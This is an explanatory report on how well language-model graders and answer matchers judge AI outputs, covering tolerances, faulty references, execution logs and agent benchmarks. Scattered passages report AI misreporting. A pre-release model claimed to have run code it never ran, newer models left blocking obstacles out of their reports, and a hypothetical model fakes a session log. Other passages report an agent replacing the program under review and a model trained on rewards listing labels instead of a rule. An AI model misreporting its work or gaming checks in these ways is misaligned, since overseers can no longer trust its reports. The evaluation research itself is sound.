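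*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the objection from language models working on real problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions. Annotators with mathematical expertise spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. Each model then checked its own solutions. On nearly every problem, it judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly.

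However, a grader can easily score higher at marking than at solving. A grader that calls every step correct is right about exactly the steps that are correct, so its marking score equals its solving score without any checking. To score higher at marking, it has to catch only a few errors without rejecting many correct steps.

Pandit and colleagues scored graders by averaging the share of correct steps each accepted and the share of wrong steps it rejected. GPT-5 scored 86.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 56.2%. Combined with another score in the paper, GPT-4.1's result implies that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones. Graders that were better at solving hard mathematics problems tended to score higher. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a grader may need some ability to solve problems in order to check solutions, even if it needs less than the model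 it is marking.

The advantage of checking also varies by subject. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses an earlier test that found no advantage on some factual questions, but attributes this to the facts being well covered in training data. It also cites work in which models were better at generating answers than at checking them. This is not surprising for plain facts, because a model that doesn't know the date of a battle has little to check a proposed date against.

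### Which calculations are easy to check

How well a grader can mark a quantitative question it cannot answer depends heavily on the question. If a model reports that *x* = 7 solves *x*³ − 5*x*² − 8*x* − 42 = 0, a grader that can't solve cubics can still substitute the number into the equation: 343 − 245 − 56 − 42 = 0. Similarly, it can confirm that 89 and 97 are factors of 8,633 by multiplying them, which is much easier than finding them.

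Even here, the check may cover only part of the question. Substitution proves that 7 is a root, but not that it is the only real one. If the user asked for every real root, the grader has more work to do. (It could divide the cubic by *x* − 7, which leaves *x*² + 2*x* + 6, and this has no real roots.)

Questions about the best possible value are harder to check unless the answer includes evidence that no other value is better. Suppose a user wants to maximize 3*x* + 2*y*, where *x* and *y* cannot be negative, *x* + *y* ≤ 4 and *x* ≤ 2. A model proposes *x* = 2 and *y* = 2, which gives 10. A grader can see that these values are allowed, but another pair might give more. If the model adds that doubling *x* + *y* ≤ 4 and adding *x* ≤ 2 gives 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 10, the grader can confirm in one line that 10 is the maximum. Zhou and colleagues mention this kind of proof, called a dual certificate,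 as a case where checking is much easier than solving.

The refund rate cannot be checked by substituting 25% back into the question. To confirm it, a grader has to count the refunds and the orders, which repeats the original calculation. The same is true of most totals, averages and other statistics over a table. A faulty method like B's may still be easy to spot without repeating the calculation.

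A grader without the file cannot do that work at all. If the North sheet had 40 refunds instead of 10, the right answer would be 32.5%, but the question and the five replies could be word for word the same. However good the grader is at math, it cannot work out from them which version of the workbook the user uploaded.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) defines a good verifier as one that is accurate, takes far less work than producing an answer, and is hard to fool, even for a model trained to do so. It argues that such verifiers exist only where formal rules determine whether an answer is correct, as in proof checking, program execution and games. A program can compute a refund rate, but it can run without errors and still give a wrong rate, as the programs in answers B and E did.

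### What stronger graders change

Most of the graders in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and current models would do better on the same questions. If the grader in the 87% example improved until it could solve 96% of the benchmark, and its two agreement rates stayed the same, its overall agreement would rise to about 93%. Its agreement on the questions it still failed might also rise above 55%.

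But developers replace benchmarks once models can solve them. If the improved grader solves only half of the next one, the same rates give 75%, lower than before the improvement. The answers also come from stronger models, whose mistakes are harder to find. Pandit and colleagues found that all three of their main graders caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers. As graders, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble with errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

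Zhou and colleagues found that on hard mathematics problems, which their models solved 10 to 30% of the time, grading accuracy at first rose with solving ability, then levelled off at about 65%. GPT-5's result on the harder problems in *Hard2Verify* suggests that newer reasoning models can get well past that ceiling. Longer reasoning also helped in *Hard2Verify*. On a measure that penalises graders for accepting everything, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B scored 61 at its low reasoning setting and 75 at its high one. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote over several quick verdicts made almost no difference.

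Evidence from 2026 is mixed. The current models that Farrag tested rarely passed a faulty program, but the programs were short and the models read them in full. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many frontier models on rubrics for longer research and coding tasks and found substantial noise in their verdicts on individual criteria.

For tool-assisted answers, a grader's solving ability also depends on which tools and files it has. A current model could easily answer the refund question with an interpreter and the workbook, but cannot answer it when grading from the final text alone. A developer who tests a grader's solving ability with tools and files, then has it grade without them, will wrongly count the refund question as one the grader can solve.

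## What still goes wrong when the grader has the right number?

A language-model grader that has the correct reference answer of 25% still has to decide whether the model's answer is the same number, which the model may have written as "0.25", "one in four" or "roughly 25.0% of orders". A deterministic checker can also make this comparison. Papers often call both kinds of grader verifiers, but the narrower word "matcher" fits one that only compares an answer with a reference.

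### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose the reference is 0.25 and the model replies, "The shop refunded 100 of its 400 orders, or 25%." A matcher needs four steps:

1. **Extract the final answer.** The sentence contains three numbers. A program that takes the first one gets 100.
2. **Normalise it.** The matcher removes the full stop, spaces, thousands separators and formatting commands, so that "1,000." and "1000" become the same text.
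3. **Convert units.** 25% becomes 0.25, and 3 hours becomes 180 minutes.
4. **Compare.** The matcher tests whether the two values are equal or close enough.

A mistake in any step can make a correct answer look wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such mistakes and reports that the extraction method alone can change scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

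Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested the early steps by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that kept their meaning. Any rejection was therefore an error, and nobody had to judge the results. Four widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. When Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library, ran on its default settings, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of its failures. It accepted the typesetting code for ½ but rejected the same code followed by a full stop.

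Another of the four never rejected a correct rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them because it crashed or ran out of time. If a developer counts a missing verdict as a fail, these become false rejections. The figures show that two developers can get different scores from the same answers, but they don't predict error rates on a benchmark, because real answers don't contain Xin's rewrites in the same proportions.

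### How close is close enough?

Two correct programs may print slightly different digits, so developers usually allow some tolerance. A common rule accepts an answer *x* for a reference *r* if

|*x* − *r*| ≤ max(*a*, ρ|*r*|).

Here *a* is an absolute tolerance, a fixed amount, and ρ is a relative tolerance, a fraction of the reference. The absolute tolerance matters when the reference is near zero. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 0.00000000000000006, which would fail a check against a reference of 0 if the check used only a relative tolerance.

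One setting of the tolerances rarely suits every question. With *a* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.0001, the rule allows a gap of 0.01 around a reference p-value of 0.049, so it accepts 0.051. (A p-value is the probability of getting data at least this extreme if there is no real effect.) But researchers often call a result significant only below 0.05, so the two values lead to opposite conclusions. For a reference sales total of 48,273, the same setting allows a gap of about 4.8, so the rule rejects 48,300, even though that answer is correct to three significant figures.

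Raising ρ to 0.001 fixes the second problem, because the allowed gap grows to about 48. But the matcher would then also accept 48,230, the total from a program that missed an order worth 43, because the rule checks only the size of the gap, not its cause. For rounded totals, a better method is to round the reference to as many significant figures as the answer has. The reference then becomes 48,300 for an answer of 48,300, which matches, and 48,270 for an answer of 48,230, which doesn't. The developer also has to require a minimum number of figures, or the matcher will accept 50,000.

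Counts usually need no tolerance. One of Xin's matchers used a relative tolerance of 0.0001. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more, because a difference of one is then at most 0.01%. Its false acceptance rate on these answers was 16%, but that figure depends entirely on the share of references in the test that were 10,000 or more.

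*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports the same error in a human audit of a checker for scientific outputs. Among 200 outputs, the checker passed two circuit results that were one unit off but within its relative tolerance. It also rejected six surfaces that had the right shape but were divided into a different mesh of triangles or other pieces.

### Disputes that a tolerance does not settle

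Sometimes the disagreement is about what the question asked for. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people mark thousands of disputed answers and explain their decisions, then sorted the explanations into more than 30 patterns. Some of these patterns work as rules for graders, such as accepting both "5" and "−5" when a question asks how far a value fell.

Percentages cause two problems. If the reference answer is 0.25, a matcher that drops the percent sign without dividing by 100 will reject 25%, which is correct, and accept 0.25%, which is wrong. When Xin tried 20 answers written with a percent sign, one matcher accepted all of them and two accepted none. A question about how much a percentage changed can also be ambiguous, because a refund rate that goes from 20% to 25% has risen by 5 percentage points, or by 25%.

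Rounding partway through a calculation can cause a larger error than rounding at the end. A shop that refunds one order in three will refund 4,000 of 12,000 orders. A model that first rounds the rate to 0.33 gets 3,960, which is 1% too low. Liu and colleagues reject an answer that has more decimal places than the reference but rounds to a different value. If the reference is 0.333, their rule would accept 0.3328 and reject 0.3321.

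Some quantities have more than one standard definition. If four orders, one of them refunded, are recorded as three zeros and a one, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.75. Dividing by 4 gives the population variance, 0.1875, and dividing by 3 gives the sample variance, 0.25. By default, `var` in the Python library NumPy divides by the number of values, while `var` in pandas divides by one less, so two reasonable programs can return variances that differ by a third. For all 400 orders in the workbook, the two variances are 0.1875 and about 0.1880, and a tolerance of 1% would accept either. If the question doesn't specify which variance to compute, the reference should list both. Liu and colleagues accept any one of several listed answers unless the question asks for all of them.

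Simulations give a different result each time unless the programmer fixes the random seed, the number that starts the random sequence. Suppose a model estimates a probability of 25% from 10,000 random trials. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 10,000), or about 0.43 percentage points. If the reference answer comes from another run of the same size, the typical gap between the two is √2 times larger, about 0.61 points. A tolerance of 0.1 points would reject more than 85% of correct answers, and a tolerance of about 1.2 points would be needed to accept 95% of them. Fixing the seed makes one program repeatable, but a second program that uses the random numbers in a different order will still get a different result.

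A developer who accepts ranges as answers has to limit their width, because "between 0% and 100%" contains the correct refund rate just as "between 20% and 30%" does.

A developer can prevent most of these disputes by writing a more precise question, such as "Give the sample variance to three decimal places." Benchmarks don't show how well matchers handle vaguer questions. Liu and colleagues, for example, left numerical answers out of their test set when it was unclear how close an answer had to be.

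### Rules or a language model?

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based matchers on answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were correct, but the matchers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, Math-Verify rejected 53% of correct answers. False rejections became more common as the answering models became stronger.

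Language models can recognise more ways of writing an answer, but they also accept more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues on 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and wrongly accepted 33.6%.

Some language models match answers much more accurately than others. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes a standard test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, and a hard test built from answers on which five language models had disagreed. People labelled the answers in both. The table gives the share of numerical answers that each matcher judged correctly. xVerify and CompassVerifier are language models trained specifically for matching.

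| Matcher | Type | Standard test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Rules | 85.6% | 84.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 98.0% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | General model | 97.6% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | General model | 94.8% | 71.4% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Trained matcher | 94.2% | 80.6% |
| xVerify-8B-I | Trained matcher | 93.8% | 69.1% |

On the standard test, all the language models in the table beat the rules. On the hard test, Math-Verify graded one more answer correctly than gpt-oss-120b, out of 252. This comparison favours the rules, because Yan and colleagues chose hard answers that had confused language models, using five models that included Qwen3-32B. Also, 71% of all the answers in the hard test are wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would score 71% overall, close to GPT-4o's 72.6%.

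Models trained specifically to grade don't always outperform general-purpose models either. Liu and colleagues report that CompassVerifier-32B scored 80.9% on the numerical answers in their own benchmark, compared with 64.1% for GPT-4.1. But on Yan and colleagues' standard test, CompassVerifier did no better than GPT-4o on numerical answers.

Even good graders can misunderstand what the question requires. Yan and colleagues found that graders often rejected lists of correct values because the order differed from the reference, even when the order didn't matter. GPT-4o correctly judged 87.1% of answers with several values, compared with 94.8% of numerical answers overall.

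Huang and colleagues recommend combining the two methods by applying the rules first and having a language model check only the answers the rules reject. This makes sense because the rules are nearly always right when they accept an answer but often wrong when they reject one. In the paper's tests, the combination accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. It would not help with an overly loose tolerance, because the language model never sees answers the rules have accepted.

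### A matcher that can calculate

Matching an answer to the reference sometimes requires arithmetic. Suppose the reference for a falling object's speed is √(2 × 9.81 × 20) metres per second and the model answers 71.3 km/h. The reference comes to about 19.81 metres per second, and multiplying by 3.6 gives 71.3 km/h, so the answer is correct. A language-model grader without tools has to do this calculation in text, where it can make arithmetic errors.

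In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with 4 billion parameters to use a Python interpreter and a unit converter for such comparisons. Given the question, the answer and the reference, the model either gives a verdict directly or first writes a command to run a tool and uses the result.

To find useful training examples, the team collected 1.14 million answers and kept about 63,000 on which three other models gave differing verdicts. A language model sorted these by type of error. About 25% involved calculation errors, 8% rounding or the endpoints of intervals, and 6% a flawed question or reference.

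Training had two stages. The model first learned from 29,339 short examples of successful tool use. Reinforcement learning followed, with these rewards:

| Verdict | Used a tool | Used no tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.5 |

The model used its tools badly at first. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on answers for which it used a tool from 76.9% to 90.0%. Without the first training stage, which came before reinforcement learning, the model often got stuck calling tools repeatedly.

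The finished model scored 96.6% on Yan and colleagues' standard test and 91.9% on the hard one. OpenAI's o3, a much larger model working without tools, scored 96.1% and 88.7%. The tools may not account for all of the advantage. A version of the same size without them scored 85.4% on the hard test, but it also had different training and had to give its verdict immediately, without reasoning. The rewards may also encourage unnecessary tool calls, since the reward for a correct verdict is larger when the model uses a tool.

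CoSineVerifier uses its interpreter only to compare an answer with a reference. It doesn't open the shop's workbook to redo the original task, as a general tool-using grader could. If the reference is wrong, more accurate arithmetic makes it accept answers that match the wrong number more consistently.

### When the reference is wrong

If the person who wrote the reference for the refund question had made answer E's mistake and read only the first sheet, the reference would be 30%, and a perfect matcher would accept E and reject A. Faulty references are not rare. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database questions.

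A reference can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied factual questions whose lists of accepted answers had gaps or were out of date. Among 624 answers, graders that gave a yes-or-no verdict from the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. On 26 correct answers that the benchmark had labelled wrong, graders with only the references gave average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while graders that also had relevant facts from outside the list gave average scores of 0.65 to 0.78.

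One solution is for the grader to trust a match with the reference, and otherwise to consult evidence from a search based only on the question. In a test on new answers, this cut the average error on correct answers from 0.198 to 0.082, compared with a grader that had only the references, but raised the error on wrong answers from 0.027 to 0.073. For a computed answer, the equivalent evidence would be a fresh calculation from the file. Trusting every match is riskier for computed answers, because the reference's author and the model may have made the same mistake.

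Whether a grader should overrule a reference answer depends on which is more reliable. Suppose 5% of references are wrong and the grader solves 90% of the questions. If their errors are independent and never produce the same wrong number, they will disagree on 14.5% of questions (1 − 0.95 × 0.9). The grader will be right and the reference wrong on only 4.5% of questions (0.05 × 0.9), or about three in ten disagreements, so overruling the reference would usually be a mistake. If the grader solves 99% of the questions, it will be right in about 83% of disagreements.

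Even a weaker grader's objections can be worth reading. In Farrag's experiment, models' rejections pointed to real defects in programs labelled "correct". But if the grader silently replaces the reference with its own answer, nobody can tell a corrected reference from a grading error. It is safer to have the grader report a suspected fault and let a person decide. Liu and colleagues add a third label, "invalid", for faulty questions and references and for garbled or cut-off answers. General models were less accurate with three labels than with two. GPT-4.1's average accuracy, for example, fell from 81.1% to 74.4%.

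### The right number from the wrong program

A correct reference and a perfect matcher still say little about the method. Answer B averages the refund rates of the two regions. Let South's share of the orders be *w* and the two rates be *p*₁ and *p*₂. The correct overall rate minus B's figure is

*wp*₁ + (1 − *w*)*p*₂ − (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2 = (*w* − ½)(*p*₁ − *p*₂).

For the shop, this is 0.25 × 20, or 5 percentage points. But the difference is zero if the regions have equal numbers of orders or equal refund rates. With 200 orders in each region, 60 refunds in the South and 20 in the North, the overall rate is 80/400, or 20%. B's program also prints 20%, and any matcher will accept it. A matcher with a tolerance can also accept B's figure when the regions have nearly equal numbers of orders. With 210 orders in the South, 190 in the North and the same two refund rates, the correct figure is 20.5%,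 and a tolerance of one percentage point would accept B's 20%.

Answer E's program can also produce the right number by luck. It reads only the South sheet, so it gives the correct overall refund rate whenever the North's rate is the same as the South's.

A small set of tests can miss many faulty programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered models' measured success rates by up to 19.3–28.9%. Larger test sets can also be wrong. When researchers inspected programs that passed the original tests of MBPP, another programming benchmark, but failed the extended ones, they found that only about half were faulty. A single reference number is an even weaker test than a small set, because it checks the program on only one input.

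Models can also learn to get the right output without the intended method. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether the rule labelled the examples correctly. After training on such rewards, one model listed the labels instead of giving a general rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the grade. If the regions happen to have equal numbers of orders this month, B gives the user the right refund rate, but it gives a wrong one when the user reruns it next month and the South has three times as many orders. If a developer wants to reward sound methods, accepting a correct number from a faulty method counts as a false acceptance. The developer can make such accidents less likely by choosing data on which common mistakes change the answer, such as regions with unequal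 numbers of orders and different refund rates.

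## What does a record of the code and its output tell the grader?

In the refund example, C's model misreported its program's output and D's model never ran its program. Real models do similar things. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code it had not run.

Current models can also mislead by leaving something out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports two tests in which the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An omission is harder to notice than a false claim. If the North sheet had failed to load and the model had reported South's 30% without mentioning the failure, the answer would read exactly like answer E.

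*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) compared what voice agents told their customers with what the agents did. Fourteen agents took simulated calls to an electricity company's billing line. A language model played the customer, who could hear the agent but couldn't see the accounts. In 2,072 calls, the customer was satisfied that the agent had done what was asked. A grader that also read the recorded tool calls and their results failed 1,122 of those calls, or 54.2%. Not every failure involved a false statement, since an agent could also fail by leaving out a required figure. But a grader that sees only the final text, like the customer, can't check the agent's statements against a record of what it did.

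### Why the system has to keep the record

A model can write a convincing log as easily as a convincing answer. Suppose D's model added text that looked like a Python session ending in 0.28. The grader would see a program, an output and a matching percentage, all written by the model. Telling models to show their output therefore doesn't expose D, but an execution record does, as long as the model's code can't alter it.

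Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, their study of coding agents. They class everything the agent produced as testimony, including the output of tests it ran while working, and count only checks run by the reviewing side as "grounded evidence". The system can log the agent's tests accurately, but the agent chose those tests and may have overlooked the same case in them as in its code.

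One agent in the study had to make the web framework Django reject values other than true and false in a certain kind of query. It added a check that the value was in `(True, False)` and wrote a test for the new behaviour. But Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the check accepted the number 1 and the official test failed.

A grader also has to check which program the log refers to. Farrag gave a coding agent 300 short programs to review, with permission to run code. The logs contained commands for 171 of the reviews. In 168 of these, the agent first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. A grader that checked only whether a program had run would have missed the replacement.

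Even a match between the prose and the log can be a coincidence. If a program prints 50 different whole percentages, an invented whole percentage has roughly an even chance of matching one. So the grader needs to find the line that answers the question. It may also have to choose between runs, because a model that first read one sheet and then corrected itself would leave both 0.3 and 0.25 in its log.

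### Grading code with and without its output

*BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much execution results help graders. The researchers built a public website, BigCodeArena, where a user types a programming request and two anonymous models answer it. The site runs both programs, and the user tries them and votes for the better one. In five months it collected more than 14,000 conversations involving 10 models. The researchers then dropped conversations with fewer than two turns or no executed code, which left 4,731 votes.

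These votes form BigCodeReward, a benchmark that measures how often a grader agrees with the human voter. The grader chooses the first answer, the second or a tie. Votes that both answers were bad count as ties. In one condition, the grader receives the request and the two programs. In the other, it also receives what each program printed, any error messages and, for programs with a visual result, a screenshot.

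The table covers six of the 15 graders and gives the share of votes each one matched. It includes the two categories closest to the refund question: scientific computing (numerical and data work) and problem solving (algorithms and logic).

| Grader | All votes, code only | All votes, with results | Scientific, code only | Scientific, with results | Problem solving, code only | Problem solving, with results |
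|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% | 53.3% | 63.0% | 43.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7% | 60.0% | 52.5% | 58.4% | 45.2% | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% | 52.7% | 59.9% | 52.0% | 57.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% | 56.6% | 62.7% | 57.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% | 57.4% | 63.7% | 52.2% | 63.1% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% | 54.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% | 54.5% |

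Execution results helped 13 of the 15 graders, with two exceptions, both InternVL3 models. Among those 13, the average gain was largest for diagrams, at about 14 percentage points, probably because it is hard to picture a diagram from its code. The gain was about 7 points in both scientific computing and problem solving, more than in web design or games, although Zhuo and colleagues describe the gains in problem solving as smaller.

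The InternVL3 results show that more evidence can make a grader worse. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that some models become unstable when they combine text with images. The 78B model's results fit this explanation because it improved on problem solving, where many programs just print text, and got worse in every other category.

Even with execution results, the best model grader disagreed with a third of the votes. Some disagreement is unavoidable because people also disagree. Two experienced programmers who re-judged 470 of the comparisons agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. The programmers could also click through the programs, while the model graders saw only a first screenshot. These graders date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may come closer to the programmers' agreement rates.

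BigCodeReward measures preferences, which limits what it can show about whether a calculation is correct. Someone may prefer a program because it is better explained or easier to use. If two programs print 25% and 20% for the refund rate, a grader that sees both outputs can conclude that at least one is wrong, but not which one.

### When a passing test is good evidence

A test result is useful to the extent that correct and wrong answers produce different results. If a program passes a test, the odds that it is correct become

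odds after = odds before × P(pass | correct) / P(pass | wrong).

Suppose half of a set of programs are correct, and that every correct program and 40% of the wrong ones pass a test. A pass then raises the chance that a program is correct from 50% to about 71%. If all the wrong programs pass too, the chance stays at 50%.

This helps explain why studies disagree about whether graders benefit from test results. Guo and colleagues gave six graders patches that GPT-5.4 had written to fix reported problems in open-source software. The graders could accept a patch, reject it or answer "uncertain". In the first condition, they received an organised but unchecked summary of the changes, the requirements and possible gaps. In the second, they received the results of the official tests. The table covers 122 patches, 90 wrong and 32 correct.

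| Grader | Wrong patches rejected, unchecked summary | Wrong patches rejected, test results | Correct patches rejected, unchecked summary | Correct patches rejected, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 98% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 96% | 66% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 91% | 44% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 51% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 90% | 19% | 0% |
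| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 100% | 62% | 0% |

When given the test results, all six graders caught more wrong patches, and five also rejected fewer correct ones. But the results came from the official tests, which were also used to determine which patches counted as correct. A simple program that accepted every patch with a passing result would have scored 100%. Guo and colleagues therefore call the experiment an upper bound. It shows that most of these graders can read a decisive result, which is much easier than judging a patch.

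Some graders had trouble reading even a clear test result. In the false rejections that remained in a separate set of patches, smaller models had written that the official tests failed while citing evidence that they passed. Guo and colleagues recommend letting an ordinary program act on a clear result instead of asking a small model to read it again.

Farrag cites an apparently conflicting result from a 2026 study by Zhan and colleagues, in which telling two graders that all tests had passed had no significant effect on their judgments. The two findings are compatible if the message carried little information. Researchers studying patch correctness often start with patches that have already passed their tests and try to determine which are really correct. If Zhan and colleagues' graders saw only such patches, "all tests passed" was true of both correct and wrong ones, so ignoring it was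 reasonable. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the results separated correct from wrong patches perfectly.

Farrag's own experiment falls between these extremes. Many programming tasks include a few examples of an input and its expected output. Farrag ran each program on these examples and showed six graders the results. False rejections fell by 1.5 percentage points and false acceptances by 0.5. After Farrag corrected the faulty labels, the drop in false rejections shrank to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from no change. Such a small effect is plausible for short programs, because a capable grader can often work out simple examples without help, and a program with a subtle fault may still pass them.

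Outside a benchmark, there are usually no official tests, so someone has to write them. Guo and colleagues had a language model generate a test for each patch and kept the test only if the unpatched software failed it. Of the patches that failed such a test, 82% were wrong, while only 30% of those that passed were correct. Across all 121 patches in the experiment, 74% were wrong and 26% correct, so passing a test barely raised the chance that a patch was correct.

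Irrelevant errors in a record can also mislead graders. In an early trial by the same researchers, an execution error unrelated to the patch led a grader to reject four of five correct patches.

### Tests that pass wrong programs

A line reading "passed" may mean only that a test program finished without an error. Farrag found an extreme case in the released version of a study that used the MBPP problems. Each test file defined a function containing three checks but never called it, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 that the benchmark had labelled faulty. A grader with the original log would have seen a successful run for each of them. When Farrag made the files call their checks, none of those 252 passed.

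Tests that do run can still miss requirements. *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark on fixing security vulnerabilities, reports that an expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. The expert settled disagreements between two graders, so faulty patches that both graders approved could have gone unnoticed.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had software maintainers review patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. The maintainers would not have merged many of them. METR points out that the comparison with human developers isn't equal, because the models had one attempt and people usually revise their work after feedback.

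A grader can catch some of what tests miss, but it also makes mistakes that the record would have prevented. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a grader rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed tests designed to reproduce the original bug. Many of its reasons, such as failure to address the root cause, were outside what such tests cover. For five patches, however, its reasons included compilation errors. The test record refuted this, because code that doesn't compile can't pass those tests.

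### A log that contained the mistake

A grader may not recognise a mistake even when the log records it. Im (2026) studied this in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* using tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent can read and change a database, and a written policy governs which changes it may make. In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a flight, and the agent cancelled it even though the policy did not allow it to. The conversation ended politely.

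Im ran 2,160 episodes, using 90 tasks, two agent models, four combinations of safeguards and three repetitions. Four methods scored every episode:

- **Native scoring.** The benchmark's own deterministic checker compares the final database and the required actions with a reference.
- **A grader.** GPT-4.1 mini reads the conversation and the log of tool calls, with long results shortened, and returns pass or fail.
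- **The same grader with the policy.** Its prompt also contains the full policy document.
- **A simple rule.** A program checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one happened. The episode passes if both answers are yes or both are no.

The grader without the policy gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it marked an episode twice, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes.

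Both figures look better than they are. By Im's counts, the grader passed about 96% of all episodes and native scoring passed 53%. Two methods with those pass rates would agree 53% of the time by chance, so Cohen's κ is only about 0.07. A grader that passes nearly everything would also give the same verdict twice about 90% of the time by chance. After testing 21 graders, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) argue more generally in *Reliability without Validity* that raw agreement overstates how well a grader tells good answers from bad ones.

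The grader passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed, but failed only 17 that native scoring passed.

To find out which method was right, two people labelled 120 episodes without seeing the automatic verdicts. Im weighted the sample to represent all 2,160 episodes. Native scoring agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly 81.8% of the time, and the grader agreed 58.4% of the time. A rule that always answered "yes" would have agreed 56.8% of the time. In 39.9% of episodes, the grader passed work that the people had failed, and in 1.8% it failed work that they had passed.

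The grader passed all 11 episodes in the sample in which the agent made a forbidden change, whether or not it had the policy. Im then repeated the test with complete transcripts and two stronger graders. The next table also gives the number of episodes each method wrongly failed, out of 55 that the people had judged correct in every respect.

| Method | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct episodes failed, of 55 |
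|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest of the three, was much better at noticing forbidden changes, but giving it the policy document made it reject most of the good episodes too. The extra information did not make it more accurate overall.

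The simple rule was bound to catch all 11 forbidden changes because of how Im defined them. An episode counted if people judged the agent's decision wrong and the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, and the rule tests exactly that second condition. A fairer test is all 53 episodes in which people judged the decision to change or not change the database to be wrong. The rule caught 24 of these, native scoring caught 40, and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34. In 25 of the 29 episodes the rule missed, the agent was supposed to change something and did, but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

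The rule also used the benchmark's reference to determine whether each task calls for a change, which the grader could not see. This is a small part of a reference answer, and a business could write it down for each type of request, but would have to do so in advance.

### Why native scoring and the grader disagree

Native scoring and the grader partly measured different things. Native scoring compares the final state of the database with the expected one, regardless of how the agent got there. The grader assesses how the conversation went, without access to the expected state. Their scores can therefore differ when an agent handles a conversation politely but cancels the wrong booking, or handles it clumsily but makes the right changes.

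Native scoring failed episodes that people considered correct in 11.2% of the weighted sample. It can also miss policy violations that don't show in the final state. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data in the airline tasks violated the policy even though the final database matched the reference.

People also find it hard to judge whether an agent followed the policy. Even after meeting to agree on their criteria, the two human markers disagreed on a quarter of the episodes (κ = 0.31). None of the four automatic methods judged compliance better than a rule that called every episode compliant.

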